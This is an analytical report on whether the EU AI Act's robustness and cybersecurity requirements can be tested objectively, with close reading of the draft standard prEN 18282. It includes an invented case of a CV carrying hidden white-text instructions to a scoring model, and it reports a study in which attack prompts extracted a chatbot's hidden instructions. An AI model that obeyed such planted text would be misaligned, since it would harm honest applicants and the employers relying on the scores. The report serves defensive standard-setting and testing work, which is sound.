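Defences have improved since 2018. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, the best defence that Athalye and colleagues examined that year kept 47% accuracy, compared with 75.28% for the current leader. Progress seems to have slowed, or at least moved elsewhere, since the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Both accuracy figures are upper bounds, because a new attack could lower them. The best of the six networks in the verification competition has a proven robust accuracy of only 35.49% at the same limit, but it is a different and much weaker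 model, so its figure and the leader's do not bound the same quantity. Anyone choosing a model for its security must still choose between a high score that may fall and a much lower one that is proven.

Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. The four leaders in the table are 4 to 21 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model. That comparison exaggerates the loss of accuracy due to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have a different design or were trained on more data. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the ranking. The ImageNet figure, 8.5 points, is the most reliable because all 30 comparisons used exactly the same design. Two models in the study were about 0.4 points more accurate than their ordinary counterparts,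 so a loss is normal but apparently not inevitable.

For the tunnel system, a loss of 8.5 points could mean missing many more stopped cars on ordinary days to resist an attack that may never come. A provider cannot judge this trade-off from robust accuracy alone, which is one reason the Commission insists that the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity be consistent with one another.

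How large a model researchers can verify depends on what they want to prove. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 questions about a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, in under two minutes each. Those networks have about 13,000 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and only five inputs. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved 127 of 200 images safe and found counterexamples for 33. It did not settle the other 40 within the 100-second limit. The program's developers had assembled this test set and left out images that a simpler method could prove safe, so the program would probably do better on a normal sample. Exact verification may therefore be feasible for a high-risk system that scores people on a few numbers, but probably not for a tunnel camera's model.

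Robustness can be proved for much larger networks if their designers limit from the start how fast the output can change as the input changes. The certified radius then follows directly from the model's margin of confidence. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended this approach to models with about a billion parameters and improved on earlier certified results on ImageNet by 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and by 3% at 36/255. A provider could not apply such a proof to a model it had downloaded, because the guarantee depends on the design.

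Recent re-tests of defences for language models, like earlier ones for image models, have found that attackers who adapt to a published defence usually defeat it. Robustness is also harder to prove than for images, because text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, so a verifier cannot check them one by one and needs some structure in the permitted inputs that lets it check many together. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but they cover individual attention layers within the model, not its answers.

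### What another tester can repeat

An adversarial example is the easiest result to check, since a second tester only has to run the altered image through the model. But Ladner and colleagues had to specify the exact software versions for this step, because rounding differences can change the answer when an image is very close to the boundary between two classes. They gave full marks to a counterexample that missed the required output by no more than 0.0001, but did not let it overrule another program's proof.

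A fixed attack is repeatable too. If two laboratories run the same version of AutoAttack on the same model and images with the same ε, they should get nearly the same figure. Testers often fail to hold these things constant. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute "inconsistent and unreliable" results to mismatched models, unverified software and unequal amounts of computing. They propose AttackBench, which ranks implementations of attacks under identical conditions. Testing at several values of ε also helps to expose a failed attack. If accuracy does not fall to zero when the attacker may change the image without limit, something is wrong with the attack.

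Developers can prepare for any fixed test. A provider that knows the four attacks in advance can tune its model until it passes, deliberately or not, and the score is then a less reliable measure of how well the model would resist a fifth attack.

Proofs should give the same result every time, but only if the software is correct. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition, including the winner, produced at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and most of the errors came from Agate, a newcomer with a last-minute bug. An assessor could reduce the risk of error by running two independent verifiers. The competition's organisers want each program to eventually output a proof that other software can check. A certificate from randomised smoothing varies slightly from run to run because the noise is random, but the tester can state the probability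 of error in advance.

An adaptive attack is the test that exposed the weak defences, but it is much harder to repeat because its result depends on the attackers' skill, ideas and time. A report can record what they knew about the model, how long they worked and what they tried. An assessor can then judge whether the effort was serious, but other attackers might still get a different result. If two expert teams each spent a fortnight on the tunnel model, one might find a pattern that hides a van and the other might find nothing, even if neither made a mistake.

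## Whether adversarial robustness can be a testable requirement

The Commission wants a standard whose criteria an assessor can verify objectively, but the tests that are easiest to repeat find fewer weaknesses than some others. Researchers, a testing company and the Commission's scientists disagree about what the standard should require.

### Securing the system when the model is weak

The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) set out guiding principles while the Act was still a proposal. The main one, which the Centre's 2024 brief repeated, is that the whole system has to meet the cybersecurity requirement, even if a part such as the model could not meet it alone. The provider starts with a security risk assessment of the system's design, then combines ordinary security practice with controls specific to AI, and keeps both up to date.

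The Centre's researchers found limitations in the available techniques for securing models. In their view, a system could still comply if measures elsewhere in it reduced the risk enough. The tunnel provider could keep a camera model that printed patterns easily fool if a radar sensor reliably detected the stopped van. A standard with a minimum score for the model alone would reject this system, even though it would protect drivers in the tunnel well.

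Someone still has to measure how often the radar detects a van that the camera has missed, but that is a fairly ordinary engineering question because the pattern that fools the camera has no effect on the radar.

Such backups are not always available, and the researchers concluded that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies might be unable to comply at all. A recruitment system built on a language model could be one of them, because its main evidence about an applicant is text written by that applicant, who may be the attacker. If no other safeguard is good enough, the provider cannot lawfully put the system on the market.

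### Terms that give a tester no target

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, matched the terms of Article 15 to those of machine-learning research. Robustness in paragraph 4 corresponds to non-adversarial robustness, meaning how well a model performs despite noise, faults and unfamiliar data. Adversarial robustness falls under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. This matters when drafters borrow methods, because a research paper on "robustness" may describe tests for paragraph 5 rather than paragraph 4.

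Even so, several of the Act's terms remain unclear. The Act does not define "appropriate" or "model flaws", and "as resilient as possible" sets no limit on how much resilience is required. For example, the phrase does not settle whether the tunnel provider would have to give up eight points of ordinary accuracy to gain two points of resilience.

Nolte and colleagues also question what it means to perform "consistently" throughout a "lifecycle". The question matters because attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. If nobody changes the tunnel system for three years but someone publishes an attack that defeats it, its score on the old test stays the same while its actual resistance falls. In addition, the Act regulates systems, but researchers mostly test models, so a published score may be a poor guide to the robustness of a finished product.

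### Robustness of what, to what and where

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that no general definition can fill these gaps. They use "robustness" in the broad research sense, which includes resistance to attacks. In their view, calling a system robust means little until someone specifies which aspect of its performance must stay stable, which disturbances it must withstand and where it will operate.

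They identify three "contextual drivers" that determine which disturbances matter and how to test for them:

- **Use case:** the sector, the task and the surroundings. A self-driving car needs protection from attackers, while an epidemiologist's model of how a virus spreads may not.
- **Data:** their amount, quality and type. Images suffer from blur and bad weather, text from typing errors.
- **Model:** its design and training. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

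The paper's main example compares two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One team tested a kidney cancer model with six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays, without any adversarial attacks.

This comparison is limited because it shows only what two teams chose to study, which may not be all that each system needs. Someone could also tamper with a chest X-ray, and the kidney-cancer model will also receive slides from unfamiliar laboratories. Under the Act, both providers would have to consider both problems, one under paragraph 4 and the other under paragraph 5. The example does support the narrower point that one test procedure would not cover both problems.

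### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

Agreed benchmarks could fill some of the gaps. Article 15(2), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 74* connects this to EU law on legal metrology, which governs instruments such as shop scales. The comparison is optimistic because there is no agreed unit for the strength of an attack, as there is for weight.

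The duty is also weak, because the Commission can encourage benchmarks without ever publishing one. The paragraph does not mention cybersecurity, so on Nolte and colleagues' reading of the Act, a benchmark for printed patterns would have to qualify as one of the "other relevant performance metrics".

So far the Commission appears to have produced little under this paragraph that a provider of a high-risk system could use. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (April 2026) that it was uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks. In related work, scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies for *AI benchmarking* (2025) and found that many benchmarks fail to measure what their makers claim, while others become useless as models improve. They recommend relying only on benchmarks with clearly defined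 tasks and metrics, regular updates and protection against gaming.

MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* reports on six more studies from the Centre, with methods and benchmarks for general-purpose AI models, which come under other provisions of the Act. Even for these models, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) found that existing benchmarks were not designed for the risks that the rules address.

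Providers of high-risk systems therefore have to look for their own tests. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions from November, covers whether the provider has checked for EU-approved benchmarks and whether it could adopt new ones later.

### The case for a minimum score

Most people on record in this dispute are academics or Commission researchers. One exception is Thomas Doms of TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, who wrote a position paper with two machine-learning researchers. National bodies, companies and consumer groups can argue their positions inside JTC 21, but its minutes are not public.

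In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms objected that the draft Act demanded extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. They accused CEN and CENELEC of assuming that real guarantees were unrealistic. They proposed an alternative resembling a drug trial, in which the provider defines the conditions of use precisely enough to draw random samples from them, derives minimum scores from a risk analysis, and tests the finished model on new samples.

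For the tunnel, the risk analysis might allow the system to miss one stopped vehicle in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, the provider would need fresh footage of about 3,000 stopped vehicles, and the system would have to detect every one. Nessler and colleagues accept that such testing takes a lot of work and consider it unavoidable.

They also concede that it does not measure the risk from deliberate attacks. Random samples represent ordinary use, which would almost never produce an adversarial example. For example, footage of 3,000 ordinary vehicles does not help predict how a system will respond to a van with a printed pattern designed to fool it.

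Setting a minimum score under attack would require a different kind of test, such as one that measures the robust accuracy researchers report. A hypothetical clause might read, "The model shall achieve at least 50% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255."

The clause's threat model does not fit the tunnel. It assumes small changes across the whole picture, which normally require access to the image after the camera has taken it. Someone with a printed pattern instead makes a large change to one part of the picture, so a model could pass the test and still miss the van. The threat model also does not fit a recruitment system that reads text, because an ε of 8/255 has no meaning for text.

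Robust accuracy can be badly misleading. If 2% of the test images show a stopped vehicle, a model that always answers "empty road" is right about the other 98%. No alteration changes its answer, so its robust accuracy is also 98%, and it passes without ever raising an alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the same problem with ordinary accuracy in skin-cancer detection, where nearly all moles are harmless. Counting only stopped vehicles would solve the problem for tunnels, but the drafters would need to know which errors matter in every other use.

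Published results do not settle where the limit should be. At this limit, the top RobustBench model for classifying pictures into ten classes would pass easily, but every model ranked on the 100-class version would fail. Setting any limit also means judging how many successful attacks are acceptable and how much ordinary accuracy to give up to prevent them, and JTC 21 would make that judgement largely in private.

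Two laboratories testing the same model might get different results, because the clause does not specify the images, the attack or the way to measure distance. It also does not say whether an image counts as robust when an attack has failed or only when a proof exists. Counting failed attacks gives an upper bound on the score and counting proofs gives a lower bound, and the two can be far apart. If all of this were fixed, the laboratories should get nearly the same figure. But Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because information about them will eventually reach the developers. If each laboratory drew 1,000 fresh images instead, a model with a true score of 50% would usually score between 47% and 53%, and would fail a 50% threshold about half the time.

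A new attack could make a robustness clause obsolete before the standard is published, judging by how easily Tramèr and colleagues broke recent defences in 2020. If the clause named a particular attack, test scores would not reflect attacks discovered later. Requiring "the strongest known attack" would keep the clause current, but two laboratories might choose different attacks. JTC 21 could not update the clause quickly, given how long its first standards have taken.

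Supporters of minimum scores can answer some of these objections. Nessler and colleagues want each minimum to be based on the risks of a particular application, rather than one number for every system. This would allow a more suitable threat model and metric. Even a crude minimum would expose the weakest products, since an undefended image model usually scores close to zero under such an attack, however good its documentation. But a buyer may take a pass as evidence of security, when it shows only that the model resisted the attacks in the test.

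### The case for a documented process

In its 2024 brief, the Joint Research Centre favoured a documented process and left the choice of metrics to providers. It did not want a purely advisory document, because guidance alone cannot give a presumption of conformity. It also warned against accumulating abstract requirements.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues take a similar position on accuracy, and much of their reasoning also applies to attacks. They conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" because uses differ too much. A skin-cancer detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups must outperform dermatologists, whereas a less accurate one may be good enough to support family doctors. They expect the standards to focus on procedure and leave the difficult choices to providers and, eventually, the authorities.

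A process clause on attacks might read: "The provider shall describe the attackers it expects and what each could know and change. It shall test the complete system with attacks adapted to its defences, set and justify a limit on harmful outcomes, and keep records that let another team repeat the tests."

| Question | What this clause gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the threat model fit the use? | The provider can test printed patterns in real tunnel lighting | It can also assume that nobody would bother to print one |
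| Is the metric meaningful? | It can count vans that neither camera nor radar detects | The provider may pick a measure that makes its product look good |
| Who sets the number? | People who know the system | The company that would pay for a stricter limit |
| Would two laboratories agree? | Probably on whether the records are complete | Perhaps not on whether the tests were thorough |
| How soon would a new attack make it obsolete? | The wording lasts, because it names no attack | The provider's results age unless it tests again |

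The most serious problem is that a provider could choose a lenient limit, write a justification and start selling the system before anyone outside the company has read the justification. This is possible because most providers may assess their own conformity, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a compromise, in which the provider declares a threshold but cannot go below a minimum. They calculate the share of attacks that a system must withstand as

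τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ).

Here τ_baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop it declared tolerable, and τ_floor is a minimum based on the state of the art. If a provider claimed 90% and tolerates a drop of 5 points, and the floor is 80%, the system must withstand at least 85% of the attacks. If it claimed only 70%, the floor of 80% applies. The provider records all three figures and their sources so an assessor can dispute them.

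The formula makes the provider's choices visible, but only the floor constrains a provider that claims little. Paul and Nandy would take the floor from a published benchmark or, once available, a harmonised standard. That leaves JTC 21 with the question of who sets the number. They also propose checking separately that the threshold is no lower than the floor, but the formula already guarantees this.

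Paul and Nandy tried their method on a financial advice chatbot whose operators had never tested it against attacks. Of 200 attack prompts, 23% extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% produced prohibited advice, so the chatbot failed the test. Paul and Nandy do not give the three figures behind the threshold, so it is hard to judge how strict the test was. They acknowledge that the result depends on the quality of the attacks.

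Test results can become outdated within weeks, as the same chatbot shows. Its operators rebuilt its document collection every week without reassessing the system, and over six weeks the share of false answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model itself had not changed. These were ordinary errors, but a change of documents could also make a new attack possible. A process clause should therefore list the events that require a new test, including changes to a system's data and the publication of a relevant attack.

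Critics such as Nessler and colleagues would call this more paperwork. The best reply is that a standard can specify how much effort goes into testing, even where it cannot specify the result. It could require two specialists to spend ten working days attacking the tunnel system, with full access to the model and freedom to use any pattern that fits on the back of a van. An assessor can check each of these conditions. Another team might still find something the first one missed, but a provider could no longer pass after only an afternoon of testing.

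The clause also needs to make it possible for a system to fail. If a provider can excuse any bad result with a written justification, no system is too insecure to sell, which contradicts the Joint Research Centre's 2023 conclusion that some systems may be unable to comply. The clause could require the provider to set its limit on harmful outcomes before testing starts and forbid it to relax the limit afterwards.

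### Tests for particular uses

A third group would keep a general standard and add more specific ones. In June 2023 ENISA proposed three layers of good practice: basic cybersecurity, AI-specific measures and sector-specific measures. Tamponi and colleagues want a similar structure for robustness. General standards would set principles and vocabulary, and standards for each domain would list the relevant disturbances and how to test for them. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of current methods and benchmarks that providers could contribute to.

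This approach does best on the five questions. A standard for road-tunnel cameras could specify a set of printed patterns, their sizes and positions, the lighting, and how many vans the system may miss. The threat model and the metric would fit the use, and two laboratories could run the same test. New patterns would still appear, so the provider would also need to run adaptive tests.

This approach would require many standards. JTC 21 has struggled to finish even the general ones, and new projects outside the Commission's request are still frozen. It is working on documents about computer vision and language processing, but these group systems by technology. A tunnel camera and a kidney-cancer detector both use computer vision but face very different attackers.

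The repository also has a legal weakness. Tamponi and colleagues intend providers' contributions to be informative only, and a general standard cannot create a presumption of conformity just by referring to an outside document. The most up-to-date methods would therefore have no legal effect, although an assessor could still use them to judge whether a provider's tests were reasonable.

Existing product law may supply some sector rules. A 2026 amendment, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows limits on the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 where a product's own EU legislation protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. The amendment applies only to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as lifts, so it would not cover recruitment software. For that and most other stand-alone uses, Working Group 5 had no sector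 standard to build on when it wrote its draft of May 2026.

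## The draft cybersecurity standard of May 2026

CEN and CENELEC sent the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to their members for enquiry on 7 May 2026. Working Group 5 wrote it to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the paragraph on deliberate attacks.

National standards bodies sell the full text. In Germany, the English version of the CEN draft costs at least €149.80. A free sample contains the introduction, the scope and some definitions, but only the headings and page numbers for clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements. The headings show how Working Group 5 organised the requirements, but not how strict they are.

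### A scope older than the draft

The scope statement comes from the original project proposal, which CEN-CENELEC based on the AI Act as it stood in March 2024 and on an early draft of the Commission's request. The proposal dates that request to May 2022, but the passage it quotes mentions a law that the Commission proposed in September 2022, so the passage must come from a later version.

In late 2025 the Commission found the working group's text inadequate, and the group rewrote it. The scope in the May draft is still almost identical to the one in the proposal. It lists the AI-specific threats from Article 15(5), then states that the document "provides objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". The proposers committed to this before the group had worked out what the criteria would be.

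The enquiry started more than eight months late. CEN's catalogue lists 27 August 2025 as the deadline for starting it, four days before the Commission wanted the finished standard.

### What the draft leaves to other standards

The draft covers only security problems specific to AI. CEN defines the conventional cybersecurity that the draft leaves out as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity", which does little to clarify the boundary. For example, an attacker might break into a server and rewrite a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a language model. The break-in is an ordinary security failure, but the draft counts system prompts as part of an AI system's configuration.

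The draft has no normative references, which are outside documents that a user must follow to conform. This fits the Commission's rule that merely referring to another standard does not earn a presumption of conformity. It also means that no outside document can fill a gap in the draft. Annex ZA, about three pages long, should make such gaps visible.

Under the working group's draft, providers are to identify AI-specific vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then consider them in the risk management process for the whole system rather than in a separate one. JTC 21 is writing another standard, prEN 18228, for the whole-system process, and the Greek standards body opened it for comment on the same day in May. According to the Greek listing, ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), that standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk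 levels".

The cybersecurity draft does not fully align with the risk management draft. Working Group 5 took its definition of cybersecurity risk from the Cyber Resilience Act, where it means potential loss or disruption from an incident. A note to the definition adds that threats may exploit vulnerabilities and "thereby cause harm to an organization". But according to ELOT, the risk management draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". A provider that took the note literally could list risks to its own business that the risk management standard is not meant to address. The group clearly did not mean to ignore the public, since the introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the draft separately defines "risk" in the AI Act's terms. The note is still misleading, but it would be easy to correct.

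Two of the four principles in the introduction also concern scope. The draft applies to high-risk systems but may be used for others (Principle 1). It complements the rules on data governance, human oversight and fundamental rights but does not replace them (Principle 2).

### From circumstances to risks

Under clauses 5 to 9, a provider starts by describing its system and ends with a list of risks. An invented example shows how this could work. The example follows the clause headings and the published definitions, but the requirements under those headings may call for more or less than it includes.

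A company sells a system that uses a language model to score job applicants' CVs from 0 to 100. One applicant adds a line of white text on a white background, telling the model to rate this candidate as outstanding. Recruiters cannot see the line, but the model reads it.

Clause 5 sets out a general framework. One of its headings is "Required outcomes", which could matter for testability, but the public sample does not include the text beneath it.

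Clause 6 deals with the circumstances in which the system operates. The draft uses "circumstances" for short-term conditions and "environment" for long-term factors. The screening system's environment includes the employer's application website and the program that extracts text from PDF files. A relevant circumstance might be a week in which 300 people apply for one post and the recruiters read only the 20 highest-scoring CVs. The company would also identify the assets it needs to protect, such as the model and its system prompt. Annex D's list of AI-specific assets is normative, or binding, unlike the explanatory guidance in Annex A.

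Clause 7 then covers vulnerabilities. The model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's text together and cannot reliably distinguish them. The extraction program makes this worse by passing on text that no human reader would notice.

Under clause 8, the company considers threats. CEN's draft calls this one "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in data, such as a document, that the system processes later. If the company also offered a chatbot that interviewed applicants, typing the same instruction into the chat would be "direct prompt injection". The company would also need to consider what the applicant can do. She controls only her own file and probably doesn't know the system prompt, but she can try different wordings with many employers.

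A third party's motives should not matter, but the draft is inconsistent on this. It defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious" third parties, a term from recital 76 of the Act, while its introduction uses the broader term "unauthorized" from Article 15(5).

Clause 9 covers the relevance of each risk, its acceptance and the link to the system's other risk controls. If three of the 300 applicants hide instructions in their CVs and one succeeds, someone who deserved a place among the top 20 drops to 21st, and no recruiter reads her CV. She bears most of the harm and will probably never find out. The company may lose nothing, so the note about harm to organisations is a poor guide here.

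### The measures in clause 10

Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. Working Group 5 turned these five verbs into headings and repeated them for five kinds of threat: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. The resulting 25 subclauses occupy about eleven pages, an average of less than half a page each.

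The public definitions explain "detect" and "control". For the other three verbs, the table uses their ordinary meanings.

| Kind of measure | Purpose | What the CV company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop the attack from working | Give the model only the text that a person could see on the page |
| Detect | Identify an actual or attempted attack | Compare the visible text with all the text in the file |
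| Respond | Deal with the attack when it happens | Withhold the score and send the CV to a recruiter |
| Resolve | Repair the cause and the damage | Fix the extraction program and rescore earlier CVs with hidden text |
| Control | Limit the consequences over time | Have recruiters also read a random sample of low-scoring CVs |

This structure is useful in practice because a company that has thought only about prevention has to consider four more headings. The last measure in the table would help even against an unforeseen trick, because a human would still review some of the applicants pushed out of the top 20. That is close to the Joint Research Centre's view that the whole system should be secure even if the model is not.

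The grid is less helpful for generative AI. Subclause 10.6 covers threats to generative models, including language models, without the five headings. In the German edition of the CEN draft, it shares a page with the end of the material on model flaws and the start of clause 11, so it must be shorter than a page. Prompt injection is perhaps the most obvious threat to a CV-screening system, but the draft seems to give all threats to generative models less space than data poisoning alone.

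The company could also look to the subclause on adversarial attacks and model evasion. The draft defines model evasion broadly, as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which covers the hidden line. Its definition of an adversarial example is much narrower, because it requires a "small perturbation" of a typical input. An extra paragraph in a CV may not count as small, and neither may the large printed pattern on the back of the van in the earlier tunnel example. The Act has no such limit on size, since it refers to inputs designed to make a model err. Unless the requirements consistently use the broader term, a provider could argue that a large and obvious alteration falls outside them.

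### Testing under clause 11

Clause 11 contains as much of an answer as the working group has given to the dispute over testability. Its headings cover what a provider tests, when, and against what kind of attacker. They also cover acceptance criteria and red-team testing, in which people act as attackers.

| Threat | Measures | Corresponding test heading |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10.1 | 11.4, Poisoning resistance testing |
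| Model poisoning | 10.2 | 11.4, Poisoning resistance testing |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | 10.3 | 11.5, Adversarial testing |
| Confidentiality attacks | 10.4 | 11.6, Confidentiality testing |
| Model flaws | 10.5 | Probably 11.7, Model or algorithm exploitation testing |
| Threats to generative AI | 10.6 | None of its own |

The CV company would therefore have to fit its prompt injection tests under a more general heading, most naturally adversarial testing. The draft's section on adversarial testing has four subclauses, which cover general requirements, identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows.

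The company might take 200 real CVs that score too low for the top 20 and make an altered copy of each. Some copies would contain white text, others tiny print or instructions in another language. The company would then count how many copies reach the top 20. If none does, it can conclude with 95% confidence that attacks of this kind succeed less than about 1.5% of the time. The figure applies only to the mixture of tricks it tried.

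The result could depend heavily on what the testers are assumed to know about the system. Testers who know nothing about it might get one altered CV out of 200 into the top 20. Testers who have read the system prompt could write instructions to match it and might succeed with 30. The same system would pass a 1% limit in the first test and far exceed it in the second.

Security researchers test AI models both with full knowledge of the model and with none. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* covers the two kinds of technique in separate sections. Gradient-based attacks need full knowledge. Rotating or shifting an image needs none, and neither does the boundary attack, which relies only on the model's final answers. An applicant who sends slightly different CVs to many employers and watches for invitations is doing something similar with far less information.

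A standard could require providers to test at both levels of attacker knowledge, or let them choose one and justify it. The heading "Attacker knowledge assumptions" in prEN 18282 is compatible with either approach. Leaving the choice to providers would be a serious weakness, because assuming that attackers know little can make a vulnerable system look safe even if the pass mark stays the same.

The draft puts red-team testing and "composite" testing under the same heading. This is sensible because real attackers combine methods, but the draft's scope limits what such tests can cover. A red team might steal a recruiter's password, read the system prompt and then write a CV to exploit it. If the testers are not allowed to steal the password because that belongs to conventional security, they could miss the easiest route into the system.

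The heading for the timing of tests, "Life cycle triggers", suggests that certain events should prompt new tests. For the CV company, a new version of the language model is an obvious trigger.

The acceptance criteria in subclause 11.9 are very short. CEN's contents list for the German edition puts six headings on page 40, including red-team testing, acceptance criteria and the first three parts of clause 12. That leaves room for about a paragraph of criteria, which is too little to set pass marks for five kinds of attack on systems used in recruitment, policing and road tunnels. The group may have placed more specific criteria beside the individual measures in clause 10, though the average subclause there is short too.

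Clause 12 covers documentation. Its headings follow the earlier steps, from circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks to technical measures and testing. The final heading covers the instructions for use, where the CV company could warn employers not to switch off the check for hidden text. An assessor could use these records to trace each threat to a measure and a test result, and would easily see if the company had identified white text as a threat but never tested it.

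### How objective the criteria are

The objective criteria promised in the scope apply to individual solutions and their goals. For example, a criterion could show whether the company's comparison of visible and hidden text is good enough at finding hidden instructions, but not necessarily how well the whole screening system resists attack.

JTC 21 uses "objective" in a fairly undemanding sense elsewhere. CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines verification as confirmation, "through the provision of objective evidence", that specified requirements have been met, a definition taken from the risk management draft. According to a note, this evidence can come from reviewing documents. If prEN 18282 uses the word in the same way, an assessor could verify a requirement by reading the company's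 test report, without running any attacks.

The same draft treats validation as more demanding than verification, because it also involves checking whether the specified requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. Verification would confirm that the company ran its 200 tests, while validation would also check whether those were the right tests for a system that reads documents from strangers.

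Principle 3 makes the commitment harder to keep, because it lets a provider use an alternative to a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" if it can justify this in the technical documentation. The principle notes that techniques for securing AI are still developing and are not equally mature for every kind of system. Suppose the CV company decides that it cannot restrict the model to visible text, because the conversion would garble CVs with unusual layouts. It could install a filter for suspicious phrases instead and document why, but an applicant could get past the filter by phrasing her instruction differently.

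Some flexibility of this kind is unavoidable, because no fixed list of techniques would suit both image classifiers and systems that read CVs. But the public text does not specify whether an alternative has to pass the same tests as the measure it replaces. If it must, the phrase filter fails and the company has to find something better. The company can replace an objective criterion with an argument if a written justification is enough. The text also does not specify who decides what is "reasonably attainable" or whether cost counts.

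The status of Principle 3 is also unclear. By convention, the introduction to a standard contains no requirements, but the working group states in this introduction that users need to interpret and apply the document according to its principles. An assessor might reasonably treat Principle 3 as either a general exception or background. Moving it into the requirements, with conditions attached, would clarify its status.

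Principle 4 is easier to reconcile with objective criteria. It states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that the draft offers no guarantee against all attacks. Similarly, a fire door rated for 30 minutes is not guaranteed to survive every fire, but its rating still refers to a fixed test and time. Principle 4 would be a problem only if providers used it to excuse a poor result in a test they had chosen themselves.

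On this evidence, the draft appears to follow the documented-process approach, and it probably specifies the process a provider must document but not how secure the system must be. The acceptance criteria are brief and prEN 18228 does not set acceptable risk levels, which both suggest that the provider will decide how many successful attacks are too many. Two competent assessors should then agree on whether the CV company followed the process, but they might still disagree on whether its system is secure enough to sell.

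The European Commission may want more than that. Its officials presumably considered the draft good enough to send out, but according to its *General FAQ*, they will review the published standard again before citing it.

### The enquiry and what came after it

National bodies collected comments over the following two months. Serbia's round closed on 6 July, according to its listing of the CEN draft, and Finland's on 9 July, according to the Finnish standards body SFS (2026). Lithuania's round closed on 14 July and Germany's on 15 July. If the enquiry lasted the usual twelve weeks, it closed on 30 July, which left each national body two to three weeks to settle its position and vote.

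Standards bodies made some effort to reach people outside the committee. SFS's *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026) advertised an hour-long webinar on 22 June about the draft and how to comment on it. Danish Standards ran the webinar with CEN-CENELEC and the Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Icelandic standards bodies.

The Lithuanian page for the CEN draft showed no public comments in June, and the British page, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, showed none in July. These counts are a poor measure of interest, since BSI also accepts comments by email and many experts comment through their national committees.

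The quality management draft is a better guide to what might happen. Its working group had agreed on the text unanimously, yet it failed its enquiry. ETUC reported in February 2026 that the draft had fallen short on both the number of national members in favour and the population they represent, and had drawn 1,288 comments. A standard can skip the formal vote only after a positive enquiry, so the draft's approval as EN 18286 in June must have followed a further ballot. Agreement within a working group is evidently a poor guide to how the national bodies will vote. prEN 18282 is new and was rewritten under pressure only months earlier, so it could easily fail its enquiry too.

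CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the vote on prEN 18282 by early December 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed the draft as under development in July. A German project record for the CEN draft may reflect a revision. Its scope is worded differently and describes the document as intended mainly for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service. EN 18286 gained almost the same phrase after its enquiry. However, the wording in the German record is undated and could predate the May draft.

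After a positive vote, the committee could defer comments to the next version, so the narrow definition of an adversarial example and the note about harm to organisations could appear in the published standard. A negative vote would force the committee to address the objections, but this would take more time.

Published criticism, including the European Ombudsman's, has focused on how the committee works and says very little about the content of this draft. This is probably because critics have to buy the text, while the committee's experts, who know it best, work under what ETUC calls "confidentiality requirements". As a result, CEN and CENELEC have had no detailed criticism of the clauses to answer in public.

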